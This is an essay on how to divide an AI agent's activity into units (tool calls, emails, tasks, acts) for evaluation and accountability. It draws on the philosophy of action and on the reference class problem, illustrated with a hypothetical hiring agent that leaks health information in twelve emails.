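# How to individuate an AI system's activities for evaluation and accountability

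## What has to be divided, and why the division matters

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and wasn't built for any one of them. It produces a continuous stream of output that mixes text with requests to other software. Anyone who tests such a model, assesses its risks or holds someone liable for its effects must first divide that stream into tasks, uses, incidents or acts. Philosophers call this individuation, which means saying where one thing of a kind ends and the next begins. Measurement depends on it, because calculating a failure rate or a fine per violation requires units to count.

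An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a browser or a code runner. Suppose an employer tells an agent to fill a vacancy. Overnight, the agent reads 400 applications, ranks them and sends 400 emails, one to each applicant. Twelve of the emails disclose another applicant's health information. The job takes about 6,000 tool calls, each of which is a single request to a tool, such as a request to send an email.

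The agent's failure rate depends on the unit counted. It failed in 0.2% of tool calls (12 of 6,000), 3% of emails (12 of 400), and 100% of vacancies filled (one of one, if a leak of health information makes the whole job a failure). All three figures are correct. A manager who sees only the 0.2% might well leave the agent running, while a data protection officer who sees the 100% would probably switch it off.

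### The units, from smallest to largest

People who test and regulate AI systems use at least eight units.

- A token of text is the word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes as a single item.
- A response is everything the model generates before a user or a tool replies to it. It may hold reasoning, text and one or more tool calls.
- A tool call is a single request to a tool. The hiring agent makes about 6,000.
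- A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps from instruction to end of run.
- A task is a piece of work with a stated goal and a test of success, such as "rank these applications".
- A use is what somebody has the system do in a particular setting: here, screening applicants and writing to them.
- A purpose is the end that one or more uses serve, here recruitment.
- A deployment is the system as one organisation runs it over time, covering this vacancy and all the others.

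*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines the lower part of this list exactly. A run has K steps. At each step, the model receives the conversation so far and generates a response, and the environment returns a result. The trajectory is the opening prompt followed by each response and its result, in order. Tool results are part of the trajectory because they influence what the model generates next.

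The units do not correspond one to one. One task can have many trajectories, since evaluators often run it several times; Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "trial" for each attempt. One response can contain several tool calls, and one tool call can carry out many operations. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had five models install the software behind published research papers, and measured the same runs in agent steps, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and sub-commands (the separate parts of a chained command). Per task, Gemini-3.1-Pro took almost four times as many steps as Grok-4.20 (57.8 against 15.2) but ran about a quarter fewer sub-commands (84.5 against 115.3). Grok-4.20 packed many operations into each command. Gemini-3.1-Pro rarely set a time limit on its commands, so the tool often stopped waiting before they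 had finished, and these interruptions lengthened the record without adding any installation work.

The hiring agent could change its failure rate in the same way. If it wrote one script that sent all 400 emails, a single tool call would replace 400, and the total would drop to about 5,600. Only one of those calls would be faulty, so the rate per tool call would fall from 0.2% to under 0.02%, even though the same twelve emails would still have gone out.

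At the upper end, the problem is vagueness. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, imagine a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". The choice affects how general the model looks, which can decide which rules apply to it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, but concede that this is "still not fully rigorous". An interface with a single function called "answer" could be counted as offering one task or thousands.

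### Acts, descriptions and classes

Counting acts requires a distinction that the philosopher C. S. Peirce drew for words in 1906. A printed page has about twenty occurrences of "the", yet English has only one word "the". Peirce called the single word a type and each occurrence a token. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, gives a domestic version: a note reading "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" contains two words or four, and both answers are right. (Engineers' tokens of text take their name from the same word, but they are fragments of text and have no special connection with acts.)

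An act token is one particular act by one agent at one time, such as the email sent to one named applicant at 2.14 in the morning. An act type is a kind of act that an agent can do many times, such as sending an email. The hiring run contains 400 act tokens of the type "sending an email to an applicant", and twelve of these are also tokens of the type "disclosing health information". Capability tests are mostly about types, because they measure what an agent can do, while liability is mostly about tokens, because a claimant has to point to something that happened.

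With that distinction in hand, three questions come apart that people often run together.

An agent sent twelve emails containing health information. Somebody might count twelve acts of disclosure, or one act in twelve parts if a single error in the agent's template produced them all.

An AI system's score depends on how its acts are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives Donald Davidson's example of a person who flips a switch, and thereby turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson held that this is one act under three descriptions, although other philosophers would count three acts. He also held that the act is intentional only under the first two descriptions, since the person didn't know about the burglar. Similarly, when the hiring agent sends one of its faulty emails, it also notifies an applicant of a result and discloses a stranger's medical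 condition. The agent succeeded all 400 times if the task is described as "notifying an applicant", but failed twelve times if it is described as "handling health data lawfully". The entry deals mainly with intentional human action, but the score depends on the description whether or not software has intentions.

An act's failure rate depends on the reference class, which is the class of cases over which someone calculates the rate. A faulty email belongs to the class of all emails the agent sent, and also to the much smaller class of emails it wrote after reading a file that mentions health. If few of the 400 applications mention health, the failure rate in the smaller class is far above the overall 3%.

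Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Two auditors could agree that there were twelve acts and that each was a disclosure, yet report different rates because they divided by the sizes of different classes. A lawyer who argues that there was "really only one breach" may be disputing the count or may be redescribing twelve breaches as one careless configuration, and the two arguments need different replies.

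### What survives re-division

Some quantities stay the same no matter how the night is divided. Suppose each disclosure causes €1,000 of harm, and a rule requires the employer to report any unit of activity that causes more than €5,000 of harm.

| Quantity | By tool call (6,000) | By email (400) | By vacancy (1) | Same in every unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total disclosures | 12 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
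| Total harm | €12,000 | €12,000 | €12,000 | Yes |
| Count of failed units | 12 | 12 | 1 | No |
| Unweighted average failure rate | 0.2% | 3% | 100% | No |
| Units above the €5,000 threshold | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Units that succeed outright | 5,988 | 388 | 0 | No |

Total harm is additive, meaning that it is the same however someone divides the whole, provided that the parts do not overlap, they leave nothing out, and the harm of each does not depend on the others. Twelve leaks about one person may be more than twelve times as bad as one leak, or much less. The night still has a total harm, but nobody can find it by assessing each email separately and adding up.

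The choice of unit changes averages because an unweighted average counts every unit equally. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the usual scheme for tests. A benchmark has N tasks, a checking program scores each one 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the success rate is the sum of the scores divided by N. A task that takes the agent five steps therefore counts as much as one that takes five hundred. Suppose the employer now fills a second vacancy, with 40 emails and no leaks. Across all emails, the failure rate is 12 in 440, or 2.7%. If the employer calculates a rate for each vacancy (3% and 0%) and averages the two, the result is 1.5%. Weighting each vacancy by its number of emails gives 2.7% again, but the choice of weights then has to be justified.

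All-or-nothing scoring is harsher because a unit passes only if every part passes, so larger units fail more often. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). If each of the hiring agent's emails had an independent 3% chance of a leak, it would send ten clean emails in a row about 74% of the time, and 400 in a row about five times in a million.

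Developers' published figures show the same effect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the new model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, while its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. These figures are compatible. If a response makes fifteen claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, it has a 79% chance of containing at least one error. Cutting the chance per claim by a third lowers that to 64%, a fall of about 19%. A reader who sees only the per-claim figure will think the model improved more than a reader who sees only the per-response figure.

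Changing the unit can even reverse a ranking. A 2025 OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, compared two of the company's older models, o3 and GPT-4o. Of o3's claims, 12.7% were incorrect, against 12.9% for GPT-4o, so o3 was very slightly better by claim. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% for GPT-4o, so o3 was worse by response. This is probably partly because o3's responses made more claims and so had more chances to include an error. The chart gives 7.7 correct claims per response for o3 and 6.8 for GPT-4o, which implies roughly 8.8 and 7.8 claims in all. The comparison is imperfect because the second measure leaves out minor errors.

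### When a choice of unit is arbitrary

A choice of unit is arbitrary if and only if the verdict changes with the unit and the purpose of the test or rule gives no reason to prefer one unit over another.

If compensation is €1,000 per disclosure, the employer owes €12,000 whether its accountant enters the sum by email or by vacancy, so the choice of unit affects only the bookkeeping. In privacy enforcement the choice does change the verdict, but the purpose of the rule helps us choose. If the rule exists to protect people from exposure, a rate per tool call is of little use, because an engineer can shrink it by sending the emails from a script. Counting by email is better, and counting by person exposed is better still, since twelve emails might expose twelve people or one person twelve times. An employer who wants to know whether a human should check the agent's work before each appointment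 has a reason to count by vacancy, because the check would happen once per vacancy.

The employer's contract with its software supplier promises "an error rate below 1%" but doesn't say whether the rate is per tool call, per email, or per some other unit. The supplier has met the limit if errors are counted per tool call, but not if they are counted per email. The parties' correspondence or the custom of the trade may show what the clause was for. If they don't, whoever chooses the unit decides whether the supplier has broken the contract.

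### Who makes the choice

Evaluators divide an AI system's activity when they write a test, because they decide what counts as one task and whether partial success earns credit. Anthropic's guide recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. That is good advice, but it produces agreement only after someone has chosen the unit. Two experts could agree about every one of the 400 emails and about the vacancy as a whole, and the failure rate would still be 3% if the unit is an email and 100% if it is the vacancy.

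Developers choose the unit of activity when they report on their own products, sometimes because they have no alternative. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's customers, because Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions. It found that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That share is low per call, but if irreversible calls fell at random, more than half of all 100-call runs would include at least one. In practice they presumably cluster, so the share of runs with an irreversible step cannot be calculated from the 0.8% figure. Anthropic also notes that the sample overrepresents deployments with many sequential calls. The tool call is a suitable unit for studying the volume of agent activity, but a poor one for estimating how many customers run agents that take irreversible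 actions.

Legislators and regulators divide AI systems' activities into units through the definitions they write. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. "Intended purpose" means the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and "performance" means the system's ability to achieve that purpose. The provider's own documents therefore strongly influence what counts as performing well. The Act also defines a general-purpose model partly by its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", but its list of definitions does not say what makes two tasks distinct. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text of July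 2026, which has the same wording.

Regulators must also decide whether to regulate the model or what people do with it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that they should generally target applications and consequences. A general-purpose model, they point out, lacks the obvious target for testing that a system built for one task has. The features that all its applications share tend to be technical, such as its size or the computing power behind it, and these are often poor proxies for harm. They concede that technical thresholds can make sense as a last resort for severe risks. They also argue that once one company has adapted another's model and a third has built it into a product, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its original parts, so a court has to trace who changed what and how each change bears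 on the harm. In the hiring case, that could mean deciding whether twelve applicants' complaints concern the model, the supplier's email tool or the employer's instruction to fill the post by morning.

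## When two descriptions pick out the same act

In its 2:14 a.m. email, the hiring agent told one applicant that she hadn't got the job and disclosed another applicant's medical condition. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether cases like this involve one act or two, mostly using the example of a man pumping water.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house with drinking water. He knows that someone has poisoned the source. He moves his arm, operates the pump, refills the tank and poisons the household. Anscombe asks whether these are four actions or one.

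### Three theories of identity

Anscombe answered that the man performs one action. In these circumstances, moving his arm with his fingers round the handle is operating the pump, and it is also refilling the tank and poisoning the household. The phrases describe the same event, just as "the man who wrote *David Copperfield*" and "the man who wrote *Bleak House*" describe the same man.

Davidson took the same view of his light switch example, and proposed that events are identical if and only if they share all their causes and effects. He also held that all of a person's actions are bodily movements, writing that "we never do more than move our bodies ...". The effects of an act let us describe it in new ways without adding further acts. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because a description of what somebody did can stretch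 to include a consequence or shrink back to the bare movement. If the faulty email leads to a lawsuit, "sending an email" can stretch to "provoking a lawsuit", but on this view there is still only one act.

Anyone who applies Davidson's criterion must already know how to tell events apart, because the causes and effects it relies on are themselves events. By 1985 Davidson was identifying events by their place and time instead.

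In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman held that an act token consists in an agent's having a certain property, such as pumping water, at a certain time. Two act tokens are the same if and only if they share an agent, a property and a time. Jaegwon Kim wrote events in a similar way, as [x, P, t], where x is an object, P a property and t a time, and [x, P, t] and [y, Q, t′] are the same event only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′. On this view, the man at the pump performs at least four acts, because properties such as moving one's arm and poisoning a household are different.

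These acts are still connected, though. *Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer, 1989) describes the relation Goldman used to connect them, which he called generation. The hiring agent's call to the email tool causes a message to arrive, so it *causally* generates the act of notifying an applicant. Under data protection law, sending that message counts as a breach, so it *conventionally* generates the act of breaking the law. An act can also generate another simply because of the circumstances. If George has just jumped six feet, then jumping six feet three inches generates outjumping George. Finally, an act generates more detailed versions of itself, as sending an email generates sending an email at 2.14. Goldman drew such acts as points joined by lines and called the diagram an act-tree.

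Judith Jarvis Thomson, Irving Thalberg and Carl Ginet took a position between these two. On their view, the poisoning is a large act that begins with the arm movement, ends with the deaths, and has smaller acts and some of their effects as parts. According to Lawrence Davis, if a description of an act entails that the agent brought about some event, the act includes that event, whatever the agent did to bring it about, and the causal links between the two. *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?* (Ulatowski, 2008) gives Ginet's conditions for two descriptions to pick out one such act. The agent must be the same and the times must overlap. The two descriptions must also be equivalent, or one act must consist in the other (as making a phone call consists in turning the dial), or one description must merely add detail, such as the manner of the act (as "lifting a leg slowly" does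 to "lifting a leg").

### Objections to each theory

The one-act view has problems with timing and causation. The man moved his arm before he poisoned the household, and moving his arm caused the poisoning. If the movement and the poisoning are the same event, then he moved his arm before he moved his arm, and the movement caused itself.

Anscombe replied that some true sentences sound absurd. It is true that a man married his widow, because the woman he married is now his widow, although she wasn't one at the wedding. Likewise, the pumping is a fatal poisoning, although nobody could truly have called it that until the household died. This reply works well for the puzzle about time but less well for the puzzle about causation, because a movement that causes itself would be strange regardless of when it happened. Anscombe's defenders can say that the truth of "A caused B" depends on how someone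 describes A and B, but that claim about language is controversial.

Another reply is that actions are processes, which unfold in stages. The acorn precedes the oak and causes it, yet there is only one organism. In the same way, the arm movement could be an early stage of the process that ends as a poisoning. This view suits software agents well. A process can speed up, stall or stop before it is complete, whereas the events Davidson had in mind are already complete and cannot stall. So at 3 a.m. it may be true that the agent is filling the vacancy, even if someone shuts it down at 3.05 and it never fills it.

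Pfeifer defends the one-act view against the puzzle about time with a story about a murder. A gunman shoots a Mafia informer in a lift, during the only thirty seconds of the day when he is unguarded, and the informer dies a few minutes later. The district attorney asks when the gunman killed him, and a police lieutenant says it was during the lift ride. Pfeifer argues that this is literally true, so a killing can be over before the death that makes it a killing.

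Goldman's theory has the opposite problem of producing too many acts. Pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling are three different properties, so a man who smiles as he pumps at noon performs three acts. Most people would also infer from "the man's pumping occurred at noon" that the man's pumping and the man's pumping at noon are the same act, but Goldman has to deny this. He offered a way to recover the ordinary count, writing that what Anscombe and Davidson call a single action corresponds to a single act-tree. But if people count act-trees when they count acts, it is hard to see why the theory needs the extra acts.

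Pfeifer's murder story also creates a problem for Thomson and her allies. Suppose the recoil throws the gunman down the lift shaft and he dies before his victim does. If the killing lasts until the victim's death, the gunman is still killing somebody after he himself has died. Similarly, suppose the hiring agent shuts down at 5 a.m. and the recipient of the faulty email opens it at 8.30. If the disclosure includes somebody's learning the information, it is still in progress three and a half hours after the software stopped running. Pfeifer adds that a pathologist may truly say that homicide caused a death. But a homicide that included the death could not have caused it, since nothing causes itself.

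The one-act view is probably the best of the three. It commits us to a few peculiar sentences, whereas Goldman's view commits us to an unlimited number of acts and Thomson's to acts that outlast the agent.

### What students said about the pump

Goldman wanted to capture the common-sense idea of an act, but he did not survey anybody about it. Ulatowski surveyed 75 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes at Weber State University, giving each of them one of two stories at random. In both, a man called Smith has the job of pumping water to a house. Jones tells him that somebody has found a way of putting a substance in the water's source, and Smith replies that he doesn't care and just wants to earn his pay. In one story the substance is a poison, and the household dies. In the other it is an antibiotic, and it cures the household of severe infections. Ulatowski asked whether Smith's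 operating the pump was "the same thing" as his poisoning (or saving) the inhabitants, or whether they were distinct.

Of the students who read about the poison, 61% said the two were the same, while 87% of those who read about the antibiotic said they were distinct. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (χ² = 17.6, p < 0.001). The percentages are consistent with 27 of 44 students answering "same" in the poison group and 4 of 31 in the antibiotic group, which would put the gap at about 48 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 30 to 67).

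Seventy-five students are enough to establish an effect of that size among similar students, but not to find out how people in general count acts. The stories also differ in more than how good the outcome is. You can poison people by accident, but "saving" them suggests that you tried to help, and Smith didn't. Some students may have been refusing him credit without having any view about how many acts there were. We also can't learn from a survey of intuitions which theory is true, unless the theory is meant to be about intuitions.

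Ulatowski's preliminary follow-up provides weaker evidence. In both of its stories, a city councillor named Smith votes in a closed session and the public learns of it a week later. Students tended to agree that he offended citizens at the moment he voted (a mean of 5.0), and tended not to agree that he excited them at that moment (2.75). But in the second story, as printed in the dissertation, Smith votes against a proposal, while the statement students rated is about his voting for it. That error alone could explain the low score. Ulatowski (2012) still drew the same conclusion in a later journal article, that people distinguish between actions differently depending on whether the outcome is good or bad, so no single theory fits all their judgments.

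If the effect carries over to software, reviewers who divide an agent's log into separate actions will tend to count "sent the email" and "disclosed the illness" as one action when they know the email did harm, but "sent the email" and "cheered up the applicant" as two when they know it did good. A company could guard against this by having reviewers mark the boundaries before they learn how the run turned out.

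### How much depends on the answer

Ginet thought the dispute was largely verbal, and that "no other significant question in the philosophy of action" depended on it. Alfred Mele agreed. The hiring agent is a fair test of their claim. The descriptions "sending an email" and "notifying an applicant" are true of all 400 emails, while "disclosing health information" is true of only twelve.

| Theory | Total acts | Acts of disclosure | Disclosures as a share of acts |
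|---|---|---|---|
| One act, many descriptions (Anscombe, Davidson) | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| One act per property (Goldman, Kim) | 812 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Large acts with parts (Thomson, Thalberg, Ginet), counting only the wholes | 400 | 12 | 3% |

There are twelve disclosures on all three theories. The theories differ on the total number of acts, but that total is useless to an auditor. A supplier who adopted Goldman's theory could lower its disclosure rate by adding a fourth description that is true of every email, such as "sending an email at night". The rate would then be 12 in 1,212, or 0.99%, just inside the 1% promised in its contract. Goldman could object that the supplier has added sendings at night without adding disclosures at night. But fixing the figure requires specifying which kind of act is being counted, and then it no longer matters whether a sending and a disclosure are identical.

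Pfeifer argues that the dispute is still real. If the pumping is the poisoning, then the poisoning is the pumping, but generation runs in only one direction, so no translation between the theories can make "the pumping is the poisoning" and "the pumping generates the poisoning" both true. He seems to be right, but that doesn't mean an evaluator needs to take a side. A rule that names a description ("each disclosure of health information") gives the same result on every theory, so the important choice is which description to use. Maher, in *Action individuation*, goes further and argues that norms individuate acts. On this view, two acts differ because different things license them and because they license different things in turn.

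Ginet's claim is less secure where a rule mentions acts without saying what kind. Pfeifer quotes a case that troubled the philosopher Monroe Beardsley. A New Jersey woman who shot her boyfriend received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon, and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two possessions could be distinct crimes, each with its own punishment, if they were not distinct actions. Courts have their own tests for this and apply them without settling the metaphysics, but when a rule uses a phrase like "the same act" without defining it, someone still has to decide what counts as the same act.

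### Whether an AI system's outputs are acts at all

The table presupposes that the hiring agent acts. Davidson would have wanted an argument for that, since he held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Calling the system an "agent" does not show that it meets this condition. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that software engineers use "agentic" as a technical term for systems that pursue goals with tools, while philosophers of agency are concerned with intention and with mental states as causes.

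*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues for counting many AI systems as agents in the philosophers' sense too. It defines a belief as anything in a system that represents how things are, and a desire as anything that represents a state to be brought about or ranks such states against each other. On these definitions, a system that tracks which applicants it has written to and works towards writing to all of them has something like both. What a model writes may not reflect any stable state inside it, but the paper treats this as largely an empirical matter and notes that problem-solving systems would benefit from having states that function as beliefs. It also considers the objection that these systems are "just" mechanisms. That objection proves little without further argument, because a neuroscientist could describe the man at the pump as a mechanism too.

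*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) sets a less demanding standard, counting a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its behaviour *as if* it had beliefs and goals. Engineers can test for this, and the test can also help identify the reason for an act. Davidson pointed out that a person may have two good reasons for doing something and do it for only one of them. In the Stanford entry's example, a man could visit the barber for a haircut or for a bottle of cream soda, and he goes for the haircut. Davidson concluded that the real reason is the one that causes the action. Philosophers who reject causal theories say that it is the one without which the man would have stayed at home. Nobody can rerun the man's morning to find out, but an engineer can rerun a software agent's task many times with one of the candidate reasons removed. If the agent stops mentioning other people's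 illnesses once nobody asks it to explain its rankings, then it was mentioning them in order to explain the rankings, or at least behaving as if it were.

There is also a case for recognizing kinds of agency simpler than human intentional action. According to the Stanford entry, ants building a nest act in a sense that a fire burning a log does not. Pacherie (2026) argues that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of these simpler kinds. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, suggesting that current language models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons, since they could hardly deal with demanding users without tracking what those users want. It adds that a system that can respond to somebody else's reasons might respond to its own. That inference is too quick, because a good translator can follow a speaker's reasons for every sentence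 without sharing any of them, and this skill doesn't show that she has her own reasons for what the speaker says.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) objects that moral responsibility requires an author who can endorse, revise and answer for what it does, so merely helping to cause something isn't enough. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI systems are tools because their "intentions" come from outside and they behave deterministically, and that talk of their agency diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy them. The concern about diverting attention is serious, but the premises are weaker. Models commonly generate text partly at random, and the man at the pump also got his task from somebody else, yet the pumping was still his act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects more carefully that a system's inviting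 descriptions in terms of goals and beliefs is no evidence that it has intentionality. People who only want to predict or classify its behaviour can still describe it as if it had goals and beliefs.

The objections apply mostly to holding software responsible. An evaluator who counts faulty emails needs only outputs that someone can find in a log and sort by description. Calling those outputs the agent's acts is harmless for that purpose, but not when the count is supposed to show who is accountable for the emails.

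If the outputs are acts, there should be a smallest one. Most philosophers have held that some acts must be *basic*, meaning that a person does them without doing something else first, because otherwise nobody could begin to act. The Stanford entry separates three senses of "basic". An act may be basic because the agent doesn't know how to do it by way of any other act, because no other act causes it, or because no other act is the means to it. For people, the usual candidates are simple movements such as raising an arm. A practised baseball pitch may also be basic in the first sense, since the pitcher might be unable to make those hand movements except by pitching. Michael Thompson denies that any act is basic in the third sense, arguing that someone who intentionally pushes a stone across a yard also intentionally pushes it halfway, a quarter of the way, and so on without end.

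The token is the smallest piece of a language model's output, but a tool call is a better candidate for a basic act. A token may be only the first few letters of an applicant's name, which serve no purpose on their own. When an agent works alone overnight, a tool call is the smallest output that changes anything outside the conversation, and a reader can usually tell from the surrounding log what the call was for. In a rough counterpart to Davidson's remark, the model never does more than write text, and the rest depends on the software that carries out its requests.

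### Whose reasons count

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. A person can refuse the question by truthfully saying that he wasn't aware he was doing that. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints her example of a man sawing a plank. He may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's, yet sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act.

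Where reasons exist, they put the descriptions in order. The man moves his arm to operate the pump, operates the pump to refill the tank, and refills the tank to poison the household. The last description gives his intention in doing all the rest. In the hiring case, several parties might be asked why, and the answers depend on how the leak happened.

Suppose a sorting error put the wrong health notes in twelve emails to applicants. The employer, the recruiter who typed the instruction and the supplier who built the email tool can all say they didn't know, and the agent's log has no record of the error. Sending the emails was intentional under the description "notifying applicants", if anyone's reasons count, but unintentional under "disclosing health information", regardless of whose count.

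Suppose instead that the agent's written reasoning includes a plan to console rejected applicants by telling them that the successful candidate had priority because of a disability. The disclosure is then a means to an end. If the agent has reasons, it disclosed the disability intentionally, but its employer did not. If it only writes text that looks like reasons, nobody disclosed the disability intentionally, and anyone looking for fault has to examine what people failed to check.

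A third employer knows that the files contain health information, orders the agent to justify every ranking by comparing candidates, and says that he doesn't care about privacy so long as the post gets filled. Anscombe considered a similar man at the pump, who knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Ulatowski gave his students the same indifferent character. Anscombe wrote that this sort of answer does not make the poisoning intentional. She then asked whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are, and why his intentions should interest us beyond what he actually did. The law often doesn't have to answer either question, because it treats knowledge or recklessness as enough.

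The number of acts performed during the night also depends on whose reasons we use to count them. An employer who goes to bed at eleven while the model works has reasons for filling the post, ranking the applicants and writing to them, but none for the wording of the 212th email. Counting by the employer's reasons therefore gives a handful of large acts, while counting by the model's reasons, if it has any, gives hundreds of small ones. Anscombe discusses someone in the employer's position, a man who directs a project without seeing it and knows what he is doing because he gives the orders, though she recognizes that the orders may not be carried out.

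*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) offers a way to decide who should answer which question. It analyzes a configured system with four parts: the model, the harness (the surrounding software, including prompts, tools and memory), the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The user or institution supplies the objective and the legitimate authority to pursue it, so the employer should answer why the agent was writing to applicants at all. Whoever built or configured the harness should answer why the email tool could open medical notes, and the paper observes that changing the commands available to a model can alter results without changing the model. The paper deliberately excludes the people affected from the fourth part, because they delegated no authority, as with an applicant whose illness is disclosed in an email to a stranger.

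Ginet's claim fails in this case. If software doesn't act, the only relevant act may be the employer's typing of an instruction. On Davidson's view, the accordion effect lets us redescribe that act in terms of everything that followed, so the employer performed one act with twelve bad effects. On Goldman's view, disclosing one applicant's condition and disclosing another's are different properties, so the employer performed at least twelve acts. If the software does act, the employer may say that the accordion effect stops at the software, which is the evasion that *AI Narrative Breakdown* warns about. A penalty for each act by the employer could therefore apply once, twelve times or not at all. A penalty for each email that leaked health information would apply twelve times, whichever theory of action is true and whether or not the software acts.

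## Which class of cases a failure rate or capability refers to

An evaluator calculates a failure rate by dividing the number of emails that disclose health information by the number of cases in a reference class. The rate applies to an act type, which has many instances, and not to a single act token such as the email sent at 2.14 a.m. Every token belongs to many types, so the evaluator has to choose which type to use as the reference class.

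Suppose the agent wrote 40 of its 400 emails after reading a file that mentions health, and all twelve leaks were among those 40. Suppose also that it sent 100 emails in its last hour, and two of them leaked. An email that fits both descriptions belongs to one class with a 30% failure rate, another with a 2% rate, and the whole night's emails, with a 3% rate. An employer could defend any of the three as the chance that the next such email will leak.

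### The reference class problem and the generality problem

John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attend and only ten pay for. Ten of those attending are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only person who is both. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him as an attendee, 10% if we class him as a former scout and 33% if we class him as a Canadian. Neither of the small classes contains the other, so we can't just pick the more specific one. (The numbers accidentally give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so someone who paid is in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Had twelve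 people paid, the puzzle would stand.)

Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions. The metaphysical part of the problem is what *the* probability of an event is. Hájek dissolves it by treating every probability as the probability of one thing given another, so the 30% and the 2% don't conflict, because each is the probability of a leak given something different. The epistemological part is which of these probabilities to rely on, and he concedes that it remains.

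A similar problem arises for process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine Smith, who looks out of her window, sees a maple tree, and believes that it is one. A single chain of events in her eyes and brain causes this belief. That chain is an instance of seeing, of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). These types of process differ widely in reliability, so reliabilists have to explain which one determines whether her belief is justified. Conee and Feldman require a general principle for choosing the type, rather than a choice made case by case. The principle must give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, without relying on some other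 standard of justification. They think the prospects of finding one are "worse than bleak".

Weatherson points out in *The Temporal Generality Problem* that another choice comes first, because one belief can correspond to several token processes. The process behind a faulty email could begin with the request to the email tool, or hours earlier, when the agent opened a medical note. The shorter process may be flawless, since the tool sent exactly the text it received.

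### A reversal

Suppose two models each handle 1,000 cases, and somebody sorts the cases into easy and hard before the models start.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Hard cases | 300 of 900 (33%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All cases | 390 of 1,000 (39%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

Model A does better than model B on both easy and hard cases, but B's overall success rate is much higher. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because each model's overall rate is weighted by its own mix of cases. Only 10% of A's cases are easy, so its overall rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 33%, or 39%. Easy cases make up 90% of B's, so its overall rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%.

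The overall figures are the share of each model's past work that succeeded, and a manager can use them to estimate how many cases somebody must redo. To choose which model to use next, she should instead apply each model's rates for easy and hard cases to the mix she expects. If 90% of the cases will be easy, A should succeed in about 84% and B in 74%. If 90% will be hard, the figures are 39% and 26%, and A also does better on every other mix.

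This advice applies only if the cases were sorted before the models handled them. Suppose somebody labels a case "hard" when the conversation runs past ten messages, and B's conversations stay short because it asks good questions at the start. B has made its own cases easy, but it gets no credit for this in a comparison within each class. The overall figures are then the better guide, provided the two models started with similar cases.

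Dividing the cases further can reverse the result again. Suppose that among the easy cases A succeeded in 89 of 95 in English and 1 of 5 in other languages, while B succeeded in 190 of 200 and 530 of 700. The totals are still 90 of 100 and 720 of 900, but B is now better in English (95% against 94%) and much better in other languages (76% against 20%), though A's 20% is based on only five cases.

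### Ways of choosing the class

Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. This advice is sensible but incomplete. It would rule out the class of five. Suppose, though, that only three of the hiring agent's emails were both sent in the last hour and written after a file that mentions health, and that two of them leaked. The leak rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 99%. To get more data, the employer has to drop one of the two features, and he can't determine from Reichenbach's advice which one to drop or how much data is enough.

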